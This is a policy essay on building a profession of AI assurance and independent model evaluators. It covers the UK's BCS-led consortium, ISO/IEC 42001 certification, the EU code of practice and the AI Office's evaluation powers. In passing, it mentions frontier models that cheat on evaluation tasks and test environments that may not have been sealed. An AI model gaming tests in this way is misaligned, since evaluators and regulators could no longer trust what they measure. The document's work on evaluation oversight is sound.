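In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to prepare for the new profession. BCS, the professional body for British computing, leads it. The other founding members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two individual experts, Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith. The trade association techUK runs an industry advisory group.

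The consortium has an initial term of one year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what it should produce in that time:

- a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering the people who sign up to it
- a statement of the information that assurance providers need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules
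- recommendations on how to turn the work into a recognised profession

Halfway through the year, the consortium does not appear to have published any of these. In July a new prime minister also decided to break up its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had written the roadmap. Other departments will take over the department's functions, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026). But the project still has a sponsor. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium, is now minister of state for AI and attends cabinet, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*.

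None of the founding organisations specialises in testing frontier models, so the skills framework may cover it only briefly. Some of them would also gain from more certification. BCS wants the government to require AI practitioners to register with a professional body, ideally with chartered status. BSI sells certificates, and UKAS charges the organisations it accredits. Friedman expected pressure from groups that benefit to turn voluntary certificates into licences. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, has no such interest, but it is only one of several founders.

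Assessors could find it hard to stay off the register even if no law requires them to join. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026) reports that investors and insurers already take AI assurance into account, and that buyers are starting to put AI governance into contracts. If they begin to ask for registered assessors, those who haven't registered will lose work.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover

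Britain already has one kind of AI accreditation. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. A certification body audits an organisation against the standard, and UKAS accredits the certification body. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* describes two further standards that apply to certification bodies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general requirements for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for auditing AI management.

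BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first body to receive this accreditation from UKAS. Two months earlier, UKAS had reported that seven bodies, including BSI and Avani Desai's firm Schellman, were close to completing its pilot and that 12 more were applying. The pilot has since ended, and UKAS now handles applications as routine work.

Individuals can get a related certificate. In August 2026, the certification company PECB obtained UKAS accreditation to certify people who set up or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). A year earlier, when the government wrote its roadmap, no UKAS-accredited organisation issued a certificate of competence in AI assurance.

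These certificates are weak evidence of anyone's ability to test a frontier model. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might ask to see a developer's procedure for testing models before release, check that a named manager approves the results, and look for records that staff followed the procedure. The auditor can do all of this without testing the model. A developer with excellent procedures could still release a dangerous model because its tests missed the danger.

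An audit of procedures has some value, since it might have revealed that nobody at Anthropic or Irregular routinely checked whether the cyber test environment was sealed. But a certificate for an evaluation firm's management would not show how many faults its staff find. UKAS also accredits testing laboratories, which is closer to what an evaluator would need, but laboratories generally use established test methods, and frontier evaluators still disagree about theirs.

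### The EU code on outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that developers must always consider: biological and similar weapons, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

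A developer that signs the code must have independent outsiders evaluate a new model before release, as well as testing the model itself. There are two exceptions:

- The model is no riskier than an earlier one that the developer can treat as safe. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.
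- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The code's example of a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

A leading developer can rarely use the exception for similar models, because its new models usually outscore its old ones. The exception matters more for companies behind the frontier. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. If all those models needed an outside evaluation, there would be too few evaluators.

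The exception for failed searches is easier to abuse. A public call with a low fee or a start date the following week may attract nobody. The developer then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, but the code does not specify how much. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, could put a developer in breach of the law when every licensed evaluator was busy.

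An outside evaluator qualifies under the code if it has significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect any confidential information it needs. For evaluation teams in general, the code suggests indicators such as a relevant PhD, three years' work in the field or having designed a widely used test. Equivalent experience also counts, which helps self-taught researchers. The code requires no exam or certificate, so in practice the developer judges whether the evaluator qualifies.

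The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines an independent evaluator as one that has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The definition does not specify when fees amount to dependence. An evaluator that earned 2% of its income from one developer would probably pass and one that earned 60% would probably fail, but many specialists will fall in between. METR's contract for GPT-5.6 Sol would also be a hard case, because METR was free to reach its own conclusions but not always free to publish them.

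The code is more specific about access. Where appropriate, evaluators should get the model's internal signals, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with information about training data and earlier test results. They also need enough computing power and engineering support. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the same test next time. But "appropriate" means only suitable and necessary for the purpose, so a developer and an evaluator can still disagree about how much access a test needs.

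The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, is now working on what qualifications evaluators should have. In June 2026, the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on how skilled and independent a developer's outside evaluators should be. The Commission planned to select people who had experience evaluating models or had written influential work on the subject. Participants chosen this way could favour qualifications they already hold. The Commission has since published a report on the discussion, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

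### How the AI Office chooses its own experts

The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out how. The Commission, not the developer, selects these experts. It can do so through an open call, from a standing list it draws up after such a call, or through ordinary public procurement. It can also directly appoint members of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts whose appointment it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

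The Commission judges an expert's independence by looking at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would exclude many of the people with the most experience of frontier models, since they normally gain it under contract with a developer. The developer can object to an expert, but has to show that the expert fails the legal criteria.

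These experts could get much deeper access than METR had to Sol. The Commission may demand source code, the model's weights and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". It may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would show what the experts are testing.

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The chairs who led the code's drafting had called for an AI safety unit of 100.

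So far, the public evidence of enforcement is mainly requests for information. The AI Office sent developers the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office does not appear to have announced any evaluation by outside experts. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside developers' companies, but access alone would not settle what counts as safe. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the AI Office still depends partly on developers' own definitions, and that developers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing.

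### Should Britain certify people first?

The best argument for the British order is that a certificate can lead to the training it requires. A practitioner quoted in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published by the accountants' institute ICAEW, said, "There's no university course for this." Colleges have little reason to design a course until they know which skills employers will recognise, and a small firm gains little from paying for training that customers cannot see. An agreed list of skills could help with both problems. The training might also improve evaluators' work, since Short and colleagues found that factory auditors recorded more violations after specific training.

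The main argument against accreditation is that an exam needs correct answers. An examiner who asked how to score a model that cheats on a task would have to mark one method as right, yet METR's estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on which method it used. Courses would then teach the examiner's answer, and employers might come to treat a better method as a mistake.

The government made much the same objection to certifying processes. It also applies to certifying people, though less strongly, because a certified person can adopt a better method the next day, while a firm might have to get a changed process certified again. But people's knowledge also goes out of date. Britain's cybersecurity titles last three years before holders must repeat a technical exam. If a fifth of what an exam covers becomes obsolete each year, only about half is still current after three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

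An examiner could concentrate on knowledge that lasts. Dan Howl of BCS suggests that professionals need a basic grasp of statistics and Bayesian probability, the mathematics of updating beliefs on new evidence. Both will still matter in ten years, and evaluators need them to interpret results like METR's, which have wide confidence intervals. But someone can know statistics well and still set up an AI agent badly. A practical exam with planted faults avoids part of the problem because the examiner marks what candidates find and doesn't need to prescribe a method.

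Starting with individuals also repeats what Britain did with penetration testers, whose clients still received reports of very uneven quality.

The British government could set minimum requirements for testing processes now, before every testing method is mature, and leave scoring methods open. Evaluators disagree about how to score cheating, but hardly anyone would argue against checking that a test network is sealed, keeping the transcripts or stating what access the evaluator had. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) says that assessors can already apply ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work, though it may need additional guidance for AI.

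The skills framework carries little risk as long as it is voluntary. The consortium could publish it, test a practical exam on working evaluators and check whether high scorers find more faults in real evaluations. If they do not, a certificate based on that exam would mislead customers, and the government should not encourage anyone to ask for it.
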